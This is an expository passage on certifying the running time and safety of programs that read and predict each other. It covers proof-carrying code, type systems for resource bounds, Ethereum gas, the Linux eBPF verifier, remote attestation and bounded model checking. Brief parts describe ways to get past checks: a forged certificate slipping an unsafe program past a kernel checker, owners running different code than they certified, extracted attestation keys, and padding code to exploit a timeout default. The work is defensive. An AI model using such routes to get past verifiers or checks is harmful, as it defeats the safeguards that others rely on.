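The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards. At an instruction that reads memory, it adds the requirement that the address be readable. At a conditional jump, it adds one requirement for each path. In Necula and Lee's example, a kernel keeps a table entry made of a tag and a data word, and lets a user's program change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The program reads both words, adds one to the data, and writes the result back only if the tag is not 0. The program's verification condition is that, whenever the precondition holds, both words are readable, and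 the data word is writable if the tag is not 0.

The precondition guarantees almost exactly this, so the proof is short. It does need some arithmetic, because the program finds the tag's address by adding 8 to a number and later subtracting 8. The proof must show that the result is the original number on a machine whose sums wrap around at 2⁶⁴. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

The sender runs the generator on its code to get the formula it must prove, finds a proof and attaches it. The recipient then runs the generator on the code it received and checks that the attached proof establishes the resulting formula, so the sender cannot pass off a proof about a different program. If somebody alters the code on the way, the formula usually changes and the proof fails. If the check still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy.

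### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network packets to pass to an application. The kernel runs a filter on every arriving packet, so speed matters. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the readable form of a processor's instructions. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards in its code.

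| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help. Sometimes a person had to add a fact about arithmetic, which the prover could then reuse. The recipient checked the proof once per filter, on a 175 MHz processor.

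After that, the filters ran without any checks. On a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network, they were about ten times as fast as filters run by the standard interpreter and about 25% faster than filters with memory checks inserted into their code. The TCP filter made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets (little more than a second of traffic on this network) compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 packets compared with the inserted checks.

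The rule about forward jumps gives a time limit. A program that only jumps forwards never executes the same instruction twice, so the 47-instruction filter stops after at most 47 steps. Anyone can confirm this by checking the jumps. But an agent that must read an opponent's code of any length needs a loop.

### Invariants for loops

Loops are a problem for the generator because the condition at the top of a loop depends on the condition at the bottom, and vice versa. Necula's 1997 conference paper *Proof-Carrying Code* deals with this by having the sender annotate the code with loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Necula's system requires one wherever the program jumps backwards.

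The verification condition then requires that the invariant holds when the loop is first reached, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the required result when the loop ends. In Necula's main example, a function adds up a list whose elements are integers or pairs of integers. The invariant is that one register holds a properly formed list and another holds an integer. The recipient does not have to trust the sender's invariants, because a false one makes the verification condition false, and sound proof rules cannot prove a false formula.

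In 1996, Necula and Lee certified one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of a packet's header. The routine and its proof together took up 1,610 bytes, and checking the proof took 3.6 milliseconds. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version, but they had to write the loop invariants by hand.

### A step counter that exists only in the proof

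These loop proofs show only that the final state is correct if the program stops, which is trivially true of a program that runs forever, so they don't prove that the loop ends. A policy on running time has to include a count of the steps taken so far.

A later textbook chapter by Necula, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, shows how a policy can keep such a record. The policy stores the history of a run in a pseudo-register, which exists in the logic but not in the processor. Necula uses one for a policy that forbids an agent to send data over the network after reading a local file. A pseudo-register can also hold a step count. Suppose the abstract machine adds one to the count at every instruction and gets stuck if the count would exceed a limit L. A program that provably never gets stuck must then finish within L steps.

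The limit L turns a question about stopping into an ordinary safety question, since a program that exceeds L does so at a definite step. Necula notes that proof-carrying code can in principle enforce any policy that an interpreter could enforce by checking a program as it runs, and an interpreter can count steps. By 1998, he and Lee listed limits on resource use among their policies. The textbook chapter gives as examples an interrupt routine that finishes within a given number of instructions and a program that draws video frames fast enough to maintain a given frame rate.

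### A complete certificate for a small loop

An agent could add up the numerical codes of the characters in its opponent's program and cooperate if the sum equals a stored number K. Like CliqueBot, it would recognise copies of itself, but only by their checksum, which other programs may share. The opponent's code has *n* characters, each line below takes one step, and "play" ends the run.

```
1   i := n
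2   s := 0
3   if i = 0, go to 7
4   s := s + code[i]
5   i := i − 1
6   go to 3
7   if s = K, go to 9
8   play D
9   play C
```

The author claims that the agent always stops within 4*n* + 5 steps. Let *t* be the step counter, which starts at 0. The quantity that falls on each pass is *i*, the number of characters still to read. Each pass takes four steps and lowers *i* by one, so the remaining passes will take 4*i* steps. This suggests the following invariant for line 3:

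t + 4i = 4n + 2, and 0 ≤ i ≤ n.

The proof has four parts:

1. **Entering the loop.** Lines 1 and 2 take two steps and set *i* to *n*. So *t* + 4*i* = 2 + 4*n*, as required.
2. **One pass.** If *i* is not 0, the agent executes lines 3 to 6. This adds 4 to *t* and takes 1 from *i*, so *t* + 4*i* stays the same. Since *i* was at least 1, it is still at least 0.
3. **The limit during a pass.** Before a pass, *i* is at least 1, so *t* is at most 4*n* − 2. The pass therefore ends by step 4*n* + 2, which is below the limit.
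4. **Leaving the loop.** When *i* is 0, the invariant gives *t* = 4*n* + 2. The agent then executes line 3, line 7 and one of the two "play" lines, which brings the total to 4*n* + 5.

If the opponent's code is 2,000 characters long, the limit is 8,005 steps, or about 8 microseconds at a billion steps per second. The condition 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* also helps prove that line 4 never reads outside that code.

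If the author forgets line 5, *i* never changes and the agent loops forever on any non-empty program. Each pass then takes three steps, so *t* + 4*i* rises by 3 and the second part of the proof fails. No other invariant can repair the proof, because the claim is false. The check during the run is essential. If the policy only required *t* to be at most 4*n* + 5 at the end, the author could prove that the faulty agent never leaves the loop, and every statement about its final state, including this bound, would then hold vacuously.

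The counter *t* appears only in the proof. Unlike a clocked program, the agent does not count its steps. More complicated agents need more invariants. For example, an agent that compares every pair of characters in its opponent's code has two nested loops, each with its own invariant, and its limit grows like *n*².

### Putting the bound in the type

Necula and Lee regarded the invariants as the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. A compiler can supply them for some policies. A type system is a set of rules that assigns a type, such as "integer" or "list of integers", to each part of a program and rejects programs whose types do not fit together. The steps in assigning the types form a small proof about the program, which a compiler can translate into a proof about the machine code it produces. If the types also record resource use, the programmer gets a certificate of a resource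 bound without writing any invariants.

In 2000 Karl Crary and Stephanie Weirich published a type system of this kind for running time. It can express time bounds that depend on a function's arguments, which earlier systems for certifying resource bounds could not. Without this, the checksum agent would need a single time bound that held for opponents of every length, and no such bound exists.

A type checker examines the program before it runs, so it doesn't yet have the arguments. Crary and Weirich therefore put a description of an argument's structure, such as the length of a list, into the argument's type, and let the limit on computation depend on that description. The checksum function's type could then include the limit 4*n* + 5 for a text of length *n*, and the type checker would verify it for all *n* at once. Type checking in their system is decidable, and their compiler automatically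 turns source programs into certified executables.

### Mobile Resource Guarantees

A type checker verifies an existing bound. The Mobile Resource Guarantees project, which ran for three years in Edinburgh and Munich with European Commission funding, built a compiler that could also find the bound. Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues describe it in *Mobile Resource Guarantees*. The compiler takes a program written in Camelot, a language related to ML, and works out a limit on its heap space, the memory it requests while it runs. It also translates the program into bytecode for the Java virtual machine and attaches a certificate, which is a script for the proof checker Isabelle/HOL.

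The certificates were 22–32% of the size of the code, close to the 20% that people in the field often quote as acceptable. Gilmore and Prowse's *Proof-carrying Bytecode* describes a prototype that packages the unmodified bytecode with its proof in an ordinary Java archive file. The recipient's system checks the proof after the download and refuses to run the program if the check fails.

In the simplest of the project's type systems, the type of an expression is the maximum number of list cells it can allocate. A constant or a variable has type 0, and an expression that builds one cell has type 1. The type of two expressions in sequence is the sum of their types, and the type of a choice between two branches is the larger of the two. A refined version also tracks memory that the program frees. In that version, an expression of type (5, 3) can run if at least five cells are free, and it leaves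 at least three free when it finishes.

The simple system cannot handle a function that copies a list. Suppose its type is *k*. On a non-empty list, the function builds one cell and calls itself on the rest of the list, so *k* must be at least 1 + *k*, which is impossible. Sannella and colleagues report that the system accepts a program exactly when no recursive function in it allocates memory. Copying a list of *n* elements takes *n* cells, so the bound has to grow with the input.

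### Paying in advance

The project solved this with amortised analysis, using a type system by Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost. The idea is to treat the input as if it carried credit, called potential, which pays for the work done on it. Suppose that every element of the list carries *a* units of potential and that each call to the copying function starts with *c* further units. When the function takes an element off the list, it releases that element's *a* units. The available potential then has to pay for one new cell and for the *c* units that the next call needs:

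c + a ≥ 1 + c.

This has a solution, unlike the inequality for *k*. The smallest is *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, so copying a list of *n* elements takes at most *n* cells. A compiler can collect one such inequality for each relevant place in the program and give them to a linear-programming solver, which finds the best numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The solver needs no information about the program's purpose.

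Potential also helps when some steps of a computation take much more computation than others. For example, an agent might match the brackets in its opponent's code with a stack, a pile to which it can add or remove one character at a time, at the top. It reads the code from left to right and pushes every character except closing brackets onto the stack. At a closing bracket, it pops characters until it has removed the matching opening bracket or the stack is empty.

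A single closing bracket can cause almost *n* pops, so allowing *n* pops for each of the *n* characters gives a limit of *n*², or four million for an opponent of 2,000 characters. This is far too high, because the agent can only pop a character it has pushed. Let the potential Φ be the number of characters on the stack, and define the amortised cost of a step as its number of pushes and pops plus the change in Φ. Pushing a character is one operation and raises Φ by 1, so its amortised cost is 2. A closing bracket that causes *j* pops takes *j* operations and lowers Φ by *j*, so its amortised cost is 0.

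The amortised costs therefore add up to at most 2*n*. Since Φ starts at 0 and can never be negative, the actual number of pushes and pops is also at most 2*n*, or 4,000 for the same opponent. The argument translates directly into a loop invariant. If *u* is the number of pushes and pops so far and *r* is the number of characters read, then

u + Φ ≤ 2r

holds before the agent reads each new character. The bound covers only stack operations, but each character needs a fixed number of other steps, so the agent's total running time also grows in proportion to *n*.

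### What the project did not certify

The Camelot compiler found bounds that were linear in the size of the input, mainly on heap space. Among other restrictions, its type system let a program use each variable only once, a rule that Sannella and colleagues call "admittedly rather restrictive". The rule was there partly to stop programs from freeing memory they still needed. The analysis is deliberately cautious, so some programs that stay within a limit get no certificate.

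A heap certificate does not prove that the program stops, so the project developed a separate logic to prove termination. Even with both proofs, the time limit implied by the memory limit is usually too long to help a predictor.

Execution time turned out to be much harder to model. Java bytecode hides many details of the machine that runs it, so the number of instructions is a poor guide to execution time. A follow-up project, EmBounded, therefore worked with lower-level languages, down to assembly code. In *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices*, Aspinall considered most of the infrastructure reusable for other resources, and the project later generalised its logic to cover them. The rules of a program game can avoid part of the difficulty of modelling time by setting the limit in steps of an agreed machine instead of seconds, unless the players also face a real-time deadline.

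### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Checking a proof is mechanical, because the checker only has to confirm at each step that the named rule applies to the given formulas. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a notation in which a proof is valid exactly when it passes a simple type check, and their checker was about five pages of C code. Finding a proof requires choosing the invariants and the order of the steps, and no procedure can do this for every provable condition and also recognise all the unprovable ones. For the packet filters, finding a proof took thousands of times as long as checking it, even though these programs had no loops.

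The program's author has some advantages in finding a proof. Someone who wrote a loop usually knows why it ends. If the proof still fails, the author can change the program, for instance by adding a run-time check that makes the proof easier, as Necula and Lee suggest. The tools used to find the proof can be unreliable, because the checker would reject any proof based on a wrong invariant. A language model could propose twenty wrong invariants before a correct one, and this would only waste time. The author also needs to find the proof only once, although every new opponent has to check it.

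Checking a proof takes little computation only if the proof is reasonably short. Necula and Lee warn that proofs can grow exponentially with program size, especially when a program contains many conditional jumps in a row. Twenty such jumps, each with two outcomes, can give about a million paths. An invariant placed halfway splits the program into two parts with 1,024 paths each, so the proof has to cover only 2,048. They therefore recommend adding invariants even to some programs without loops.

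The notation can also make a proof longer than necessary. In plain LF, the proof that a formula F implies "F and F" contains six copies of F. Necula's textbook chapter describes a version of LF that leaves out the repeated parts, which the checker fills in as it goes. An agent that checks its opponents' certificates needs some protection against enormous proofs, such as refusing any above a stated length, because the time it spends checking counts towards its own limit.

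### What the recipient still has to trust

The recipient has to trust its own policy and the programs that apply it, but not the author, the compiler or the theorem prover. If one of the proof rules is wrong, an author may be able to prove a false limit. According to Necula, a policy for Java's type system had about 150 rules, and anyone who changes the rules has to prove again that they are sound. The generator also has to be correct, since an error there would make the recipient check a proof of the wrong formula.

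Researchers have tried to reduce this trusted part. Foundational proof-carrying code, which Andrew Appel and Amy Felty introduced in 2000, makes the recipient's verifier as small as possible, but the sender has to supply much more detailed proofs. Sannella and colleagues proved their own logics sound inside Isabelle/HOL, so a recipient can trust Isabelle/HOL instead of trusting those logics directly, although Isabelle/HOL is far larger than five pages of C.

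The recipient also has to ensure that the precondition holds. The certificate for the checksum agent assumes that *n* is the length of the opponent's code. If the referee passes a larger number, the agent may run for longer than its opponent calculated.

Finally, everybody has to accept the policy's definition of a step. Necula and Lee's abstract machine leaves out the processor's cache, timing and interrupts, so a proof about that machine establishes a limit on instructions, not seconds. If a single instruction in the agreed language can sort a long list or call a language model, the opponent learns very little from a limit of 8,005 steps about how long it will have to wait. In that case, the policy has to weight each instruction by the work it causes, and the author has to prove a limit on the weighted total.

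## When is a proof of the limit better than a clock?

Anyone can put a time limit on a program without proving anything about it. The author wraps the program A in a second program, which counts A's steps and plays a default action if A takes too long:

```
Clocked_A(opponent):
    run A(opponent) for at most T steps
    if A has played:  play A's action
    otherwise:        play the default action
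```

Such a clocked program stops within about T steps, plus the steps spent counting, whatever A does. One short proof about the wrapper covers every choice of A, so an author can get a certificate for any agent without analysing it. A proof about A itself also shows that A always acts before the count reaches T, so the default action is never used.

### Forecasts that depend on the default action

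A predictor that runs the agent waits at most about T steps in either case. The proof about A helps a predictor that looks for a shortcut in the code. For example, the agent in the proof of Rice's theorem runs some computation, discards the result and then cooperates. A predictor can tell from the code that C is the only action this agent can choose, but not whether the computation will finish.

| Source of the limit T | If the computation ends in time | If it takes longer |
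|---|---|---|
| Proof about the agent | plays C | cannot happen |
| Clock with default C | plays C | plays C |
| Clock with default D | plays C | plays D |

The predictor can forecast C without running anything if it has a proof or if the default is C. Without a proof, and with a default of D, it must find out whether the computation ends in time. The budget theorem rules out any method that always does this in far fewer than T steps.

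A default of C is risky for the agent, though. The checksum agent takes 4*n* + 5 steps to read an opponent of *n* characters. If its author skips the proof and sets a clock to 8,005 steps, the agent treats opponents of up to 2,000 characters as intended and plays the default against longer ones. If the default is C, a defector can pad its code with blank lines past 2,000 characters and collect 3 while the agent gets −1. If the default is D, the agent defects against long programs even when they have the right checksum. A clock that grows with the opponent's length would avoid both problems, but the author needs the formula 4*n* + 5 to set it, and someone who knows why that formula is right already has most of the proof.

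The referee can also run the clock, waiting T steps and then recording D for any program that has not played. Every player knows this default in advance, and no agent needs a certificate or a counter of its own. For a simple game with two actions, this requires few resources and provides most of the benefits of a proof.

### When stopping a program is expensive

Outside such games, aborting a run can be very wasteful. Aspinall, writing about phones and smart cards, objected to the usual practice of monitoring programs and aborting those that exceed their limits. Everything the aborted run has used is lost, the monitoring itself uses resources, and somebody has to program a recovery. A checked proof that the program stays within its limits makes the monitoring unnecessary.

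The overhead of monitoring depends on the program. The checksum agent's loop takes four steps per pass, and a counter would add at least two more, one to increment the count and one to compare it with the limit. Recovering from a timeout is trivial in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the referee just records D. It is harder when an agent runs out of time after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel, because its owner is left with a partly booked trip.

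The same project also planned to combine proofs with clocks. *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies* (Aspinall and MacKenzie, 2006) describes a scheme in which a program comes with a proved formula for its resource use, and the device has its own fixed limit. The example program throws an *n*-sided die *m* times and takes at most 16 + 42*m* + 9*mn* instructions. One device allows 500 instructions and guarantees that *m* will be at most 3 and *n* at most 4. Since the formula never decreases as *m* or *n* grows, the device only has to evaluate it at the largest values. This gives 250 instructions, which is within the limit.

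If the device instead had to allow for ten throws of a ten-sided die, the formula would give 1,336, which is over the limit. The device could refuse the program or run it under a monitor, since most runs might be much shorter. Aspinall and MacKenzie designed their system to permit such monitoring but left combining it with proofs for future work. A clock would also catch a program that looped forever, which their proofs could not do because they covered only runs that end.

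### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers keep in agreement by running the same programs, called smart contracts. An endless loop in one contract could stall all of these computers. Ethereum prevents this by charging for every operation in units called gas. Adding two numbers costs 3 units, while writing a value into an empty slot of permanent storage costs about 20,000. The person who requests a run sets its gas limit. If the gas runs out, the run stops and Ethereum undoes its changes, but the person still pays for the gas. Ethereum also caps the total gas in each block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (2026) reports that this cap is 60 million and could rise to as much as 200 million.

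Gas is therefore a clock that weights each step by the work it causes, and the default action is to change nothing. The weights are only roughly right. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026), some operations use too much gas for the work they do and others too little. The Foundation plans to correct this in an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which among other things will change how much gas it takes to create and access stored data.

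Changing the gas cost of an operation can change what an old contract does, even though its code stays the same. A contract can call another contract and give it only part of the remaining gas. If the inner call runs out, the outer contract receives a failure result and can continue, perhaps on a different branch. A higher gas cost for one operation can therefore make a previously successful call fail and lead to a different final action.

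The planned upgrade has made this a practical problem. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a replay of past transactions under the new prices, in which a small set of contracts behaved differently. A replay cannot test calls that nobody has made yet. In October 2026, developers postponed a trial on a test network after researchers warned about the effects on contracts that run out of gas (Jones, 2026, *Ethereum Pauses Glamsterdam Test Over Contract Compatibility*). Reviews for the Foundation then identified about 200 categories of contracts that the new prices could affect, and *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk* (Brooks, 2026) put the number of contracts at up to 15,000. The Foundation kept the new prices and rescheduled the trial for 15 December (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi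 Activation for Dec. 15*).

Anyone who wants to predict what a contract will do needs the gas limit and the current price list as well as the code, its input and the stored data. A proved bound also depends on prices if it limits gas instead of steps. But when prices change, the author can recompute the bound and compare it with the gas limit. If the bound is still within the limit, the contract cannot run out of gas, so its action will not change for that reason.

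### The eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel takes the opposite approach. It lets users load small programs, written in a bytecode called eBPF, that filter network traffic or record what the system is doing. eBPF descends from the packet-filter interpreter that Necula and Lee's certified filters ran faster than in 1996. Stopping a program halfway might leave a lock held or memory reserved, which would make recovery difficult. So a component called the verifier analyses each program before it runs, and the kernel accepts the program only if the verifier establishes that it is memory-safe and stops on every input.

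The verifier follows the program's possible paths instruction by instruction. For each register it keeps a range of possible values, such as 0 to 800. It abandons a path when it reaches a situation that an earlier path already covered. At first the kernel did not allow loops, but *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) dates support for bounded loops to Linux 5.3. The verifier may have to check each pass through such a loop, so a ten-instruction loop that runs 1,000 times can require it to examine 10,000 instructions.

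The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives a limit of 1 million instructions that the verifier can examine during its analysis, and a separate limit of 4,096 instructions on the length of programs from unprivileged users. The first limit in effect puts the clock on the verifier instead of on the program. If the verifier reaches this limit, it rejects the program by default. This is safe for the kernel, but the verifier also rejects some programs that would have stopped quickly. According to the documentation, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

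The verifier also rejects safe programs for reasons unrelated to the one-million limit. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up *u* bytes, and the program allows the second at most the remaining 800 − *u*, so the second record always ends by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately. It finds that each can be anywhere from 0 to 800, calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

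Compiler settings can matter too. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct program of two short functions that fails verification because it was compiled without optimisation. The translation loses the information that a certain value is a valid address, so the verifier reports an invalid memory access.

Kernel developers have made up for some of these restrictions by adding helper functions, which eBPF programs can call but the verifier does not analyse. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) criticises many of these helpers for bypassing the verifier's safety guarantees along with its restrictions. Helpers also weaken any conclusion about running time, because the verifier counts a call to one as a single instruction.

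### Programs that bring proofs to the kernel

The verifier rejects a program unless it can find its own argument that the program is safe. Recent projects have returned to proof-carrying code, in which the program's author supplies the proof. Sun's *bpf*, a set of patches sent to the kernel's developers in November 2025, proposed a system called BCF that keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only when the verifier cannot find an argument itself.

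In the buffer example, BCF works as follows:

1. The verifier fails to show that the second record ends by byte 800.
2. The kernel goes back over the instructions that led there and writes down exactly how the program computed the start and the length, instead of only their ranges.
3. It forms the statement "*u* is between 0 and 800, and the second record ends after byte 800", and sends it to a program outside the kernel.
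4. An automated solver there proves that the statement is contradictory. The start plus the length is *u* + (800 − *u*), which is always 800.
5. The kernel checks the proof, which has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, and the verifier continues.

The kernel has to trust only the checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, while the solver has more than 500,000. Sun tested the system on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and 403 passed with proofs. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked them in about three seconds.

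These figures show that most of the rejections in this collection came from weak reasoning by the verifier, not from faults in the programs. They do not show how often the verifier rejects safe programs in general. Sun compiled the same sources with different compilers and settings, which produced 1,588 files, and then removed those that the verifier analysed in the same way. When Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, remarked that many of the failures looked alike, Sun agreed that the collection method had limited their variety.

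BCF's proofs mostly concern memory accesses, or show that the program can never take a certain path. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes certificates that also contain loop invariants. The kernel would check these invariants as in the proof for the checksum agent, instead of going through the loop repeatedly. Early experiments suggest that this works particularly well for larger programs, but the prototype handles only a subset of eBPF.

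A proof protects the kernel only if the checker is correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while trying to verify it formally. Some steps accepted any conclusion the sender supplied without checking it, and the researchers showed that a forged certificate could get an unsafe program past the kernel. Clocks have an advantage here because a step counter has far less code in which to make such a mistake.

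Their replacement, Keel, uses both a clock and a proof. A sender might submit a certificate designed to keep the checker busy, so Keel sets one counter for time and another for memory, each in proportion to the size of its input. It reduces them before every loop, search or allocation whose size depends on the input. If either counter runs out, Keel rejects the certificate, which may turn away a safe program but never admits an unsafe one. A machine-checked proof, based on the idea of potential from amortised analysis, shows that Keel always stops in linear time. In practice, the clock seems to cause few wrongful rejections. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted every one that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had rejected.

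### Which code is running?

The kernel checks a program and then runs that same program. An agent's opponent can often only check the program, because the agent runs on somebody else's computer. The owner could publish a well-behaved program with a valid certificate and then run a different one. Neither a proof about the published program nor a clock written into it shows what the owner's computer is running.

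Unless both players trust a referee to run both programs, the predictor needs evidence that the other player is running the certified program. The main technique for providing it is remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a processor. When the owner loads a program into a protected area of memory, the processor computes a hash of the program's code, a short fingerprint that in practice no other program shares. The predictor sends a fresh random number, which prevents the owner from reusing an old answer, and the processor signs the hash and the number together. The predictor then checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the certified program.

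The hash identifies one exact build of a program, much as CliqueBot recognises only its own exact text. The certificate should therefore cover the compiled code that the processor measures. If it covers the source code instead, the opponent must also be able to compile that source and get the same file.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses attestation to avoid analysing the agent. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock. The Airlock's software is public, and both parties verify the running build by remote attestation before they sign a contract. For each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock performs the action only if the proof is valid. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip within a budget of 2,000 euros, and it cannot book a hotel that would exceed the budget,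 whatever its code.

The same arrangement would suit a program game. Both players could attest one referee program instead of each attesting an agent. The referee would check the certificates, run the agents and announce their actions. The players would then have only one program to inspect and could reuse it for every match.

Attestation depends on the manufacturer and on the secrecy of the keys, and researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors more than once. Anyone who has a key can sign a false statement about any program. An owner with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack it than a remote attacker does. The hash also describes the code only as it was loaded, so an attacker who finds a security hole in the program may later take control of it without changing the hash.

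Even perfect attestation covers only the program, not its owner. An owner could run the certified agent, see it play C, and then defect by hand, or run several copies on different inputs and pass on only the most convenient answer. To prevent this, the attested program has to control the action itself. The Airlock, for instance, holds the family's passport and a 300-euro fee, which it pays to the agency once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted.

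Finally, a certified number of steps does not guarantee an answer by a certain time, because the machine's owner can pause it or switch it off. The travel contract uses a clock to return the family's fee if the work is not finished after 30 days, but this clock also works only while somebody keeps the Airlock running.

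## What can be learned by looking a fixed number of steps ahead?

A predictor that lacks the compute to run an agent to its certified limit can still examine the agent's first *k* steps, where *k* is the predictor's horizon. Running the agent once shows how it responds to one sequence of its opponent's moves. In a repeated game, an agent may respond well to almost every sequence and badly to one, and each further round doubles the number of sequences. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced bounded model checking, a way to search all of these sequences together. Engineers have since used it to look for faults in circuits and software.

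### One formula for every run of *k* steps

The method treats the agent as a set of states with transitions between them. A state is the complete content of the agent's memory, written as a row of bits. The formula I(s) is true if the agent can start in state s, and T(s, s′) is true if it can go from s to s′ in one step. A third formula, p(s), is true if state s has the property that the predictor wants to check, such as "the agent is not defecting". If the property should hold at all times, the following formula expresses the search for a violation, as Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005) explain in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*:

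I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ ¬p(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first part requires s₀ to be a starting state, the middle part requires each state to follow from the one before, and the last part requires at least one state to break the property. The predictor gives the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for bit values that make a formula true. Any such values describe a run that breaks the property. If there are none, no run breaks it within *k* steps. The solver rarely has to try the runs one by one, because a contradiction among a few bits can rule out many runs at once.

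Take an agent with a three-bit counter that starts at 0. The counter goes up by one whenever the opponent cooperates and returns to 0 whenever the opponent defects. The agent cooperates as long as the counter is below 7 and defects when it reaches 7. If the bits *a*, *b* and *c* are worth 4, 2 and 1, and *u* is 1 when the opponent cooperates and 0 when it defects, the transitions are:

```
a′ = u ∧ (a ⊕ (b ∧ c))
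b′ = u ∧ (b ⊕ c)
c′ = u ∧ ¬c
```

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". The property p is ¬(*a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c*), since the agent defects only when all three bits are 1.

With *k* = 6, the formula has no solution. Six cooperations bring the counter only to 6, so the agent cooperates throughout all 64 possible sequences. With *k* = 7, there are 128 sequences, and the solver finds the only one that leads to a defection. In that sequence, the opponent cooperates seven times in a row and the counter runs from 000 to 111. A predictor that tested random sequences of seven moves would need 128 attempts on average to find it.

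### Promises to do something eventually

Other promises are about what an agent will do sooner or later, such as cooperate again after a quarrel. An unfinished run can't show that the agent has broken such a promise, because the agent may still keep it at the next step. Biere and colleagues therefore look for a run whose last state leads back to an earlier one, so that the agent can repeat the loop forever without keeping the promise.

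One example is a three-bit register that shifts its bits along by one place at each step. It should take in a 0 each time and be empty after three shifts, but a design error makes it take in a 1. The solver finds that the state 111 leads to itself. This repetition confirms that the register may never become empty, which could not be confirmed just by waiting.

### When a finite search settles the question

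A search that finds no violation within *k* steps does not rule out one at step *k* + 1. Biere and colleagues faced this limit when checking a circuit that gives several users exclusive access to a shared resource. They first made a faulty version by leaving out some assumptions about how promptly the circuit's gates respond. With 15 users, two solvers each found a violation in about a second or less, while an older method took 1,429 seconds. For the correct version, they could only rule out violations of lengths 5 and 10, because they did not know how long a violation might be. Going from 5 to 10 increased one solver's time from 27 seconds to 1,992.

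An agent's finite memory can provide the missing limit. Suppose that two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, one with 4 states and the other with 5. Each agent's state determines its move, and its next state depends only on its current state and the opponent's move. The two agents have 4 × 5 = 20 possible joint states. Counting the starting state, a match of 20 rounds passes through 21 joint states, so at least one must repeat. Once a joint state repeats, the match loops. A predictor that has watched 20 rounds can therefore predict the rest of the match, however long it lasts.

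Looking 19 rounds ahead might not be enough to see two agents defect together. Suppose the first agent defects in every fourth round and the second in every fifth, whatever the other does. They first defect together in round 20, and the pattern then repeats every 20 rounds. With the payoffs given earlier, the first agent earns 33 in every 20 rounds and the second earns 29.

Clarke and colleagues call a number a completeness threshold if finding no violations within that many steps proves that there are none. For any agent with three bits of memory, 7 is a completeness threshold for the promise never to defect. The agent has at most 8 states, and the shortest route to any state it can reach visits no state twice, so it takes at most 7 steps.

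A certified time limit is also a completeness threshold. An agent that provably stops within T steps cannot break a promise after step T, so a search to depth T covers everything it can do. The search can also cover many inputs at once if the predictor leaves their bits as unknowns in the formula. The checksum agent cooperates with any program that has the right checksum, so the author could use the solver to search for a 2,000-character program that has that checksum but always defects. The formula would need 8,005 copies of T(s, s′). Such searches can be hard, but this one would probably be easy, since a defector can adjust its checksum by adding a few characters in a comment.

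Some software tools can check whether they have searched far enough. JKU's *Bounded Model Checking* credits Daniel Kroening, Flavio Lerda and Edmund Clarke with extending the method to software in CBMC. CBMC unrolls each loop in a C program a chosen number of times and can also check whether any run would repeat a loop more times than that. If none would, the search is complete.

### Induction over several steps

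A predictor can sometimes prove a property without searching as far as a threshold. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described a method now known as *k*-induction. It has two parts, and the solver checks both:

1. **Base case.** In every run, the first *k* states have the property.
2. **Step.** Whenever *k* successive states have the property, so does the next one, even if the agent could never reach those states from its start.

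If both parts hold, the property holds forever. Ordinary induction is the case *k* = 1.

Suppose we change the three-bit agent so that its counter always returns to 0 after 5. The code still contains the instruction to defect at 7, but the counter never gets there. Ordinary induction cannot prove this, because its step must also hold for states the agent never reaches. The step fails at 6, where the agent is not defecting but may defect one step later. With *k* = 2 the proof succeeds. The step would fail only if two safe states in a row could be followed by 7. The second would have to be 6, and no state now leads to 6.

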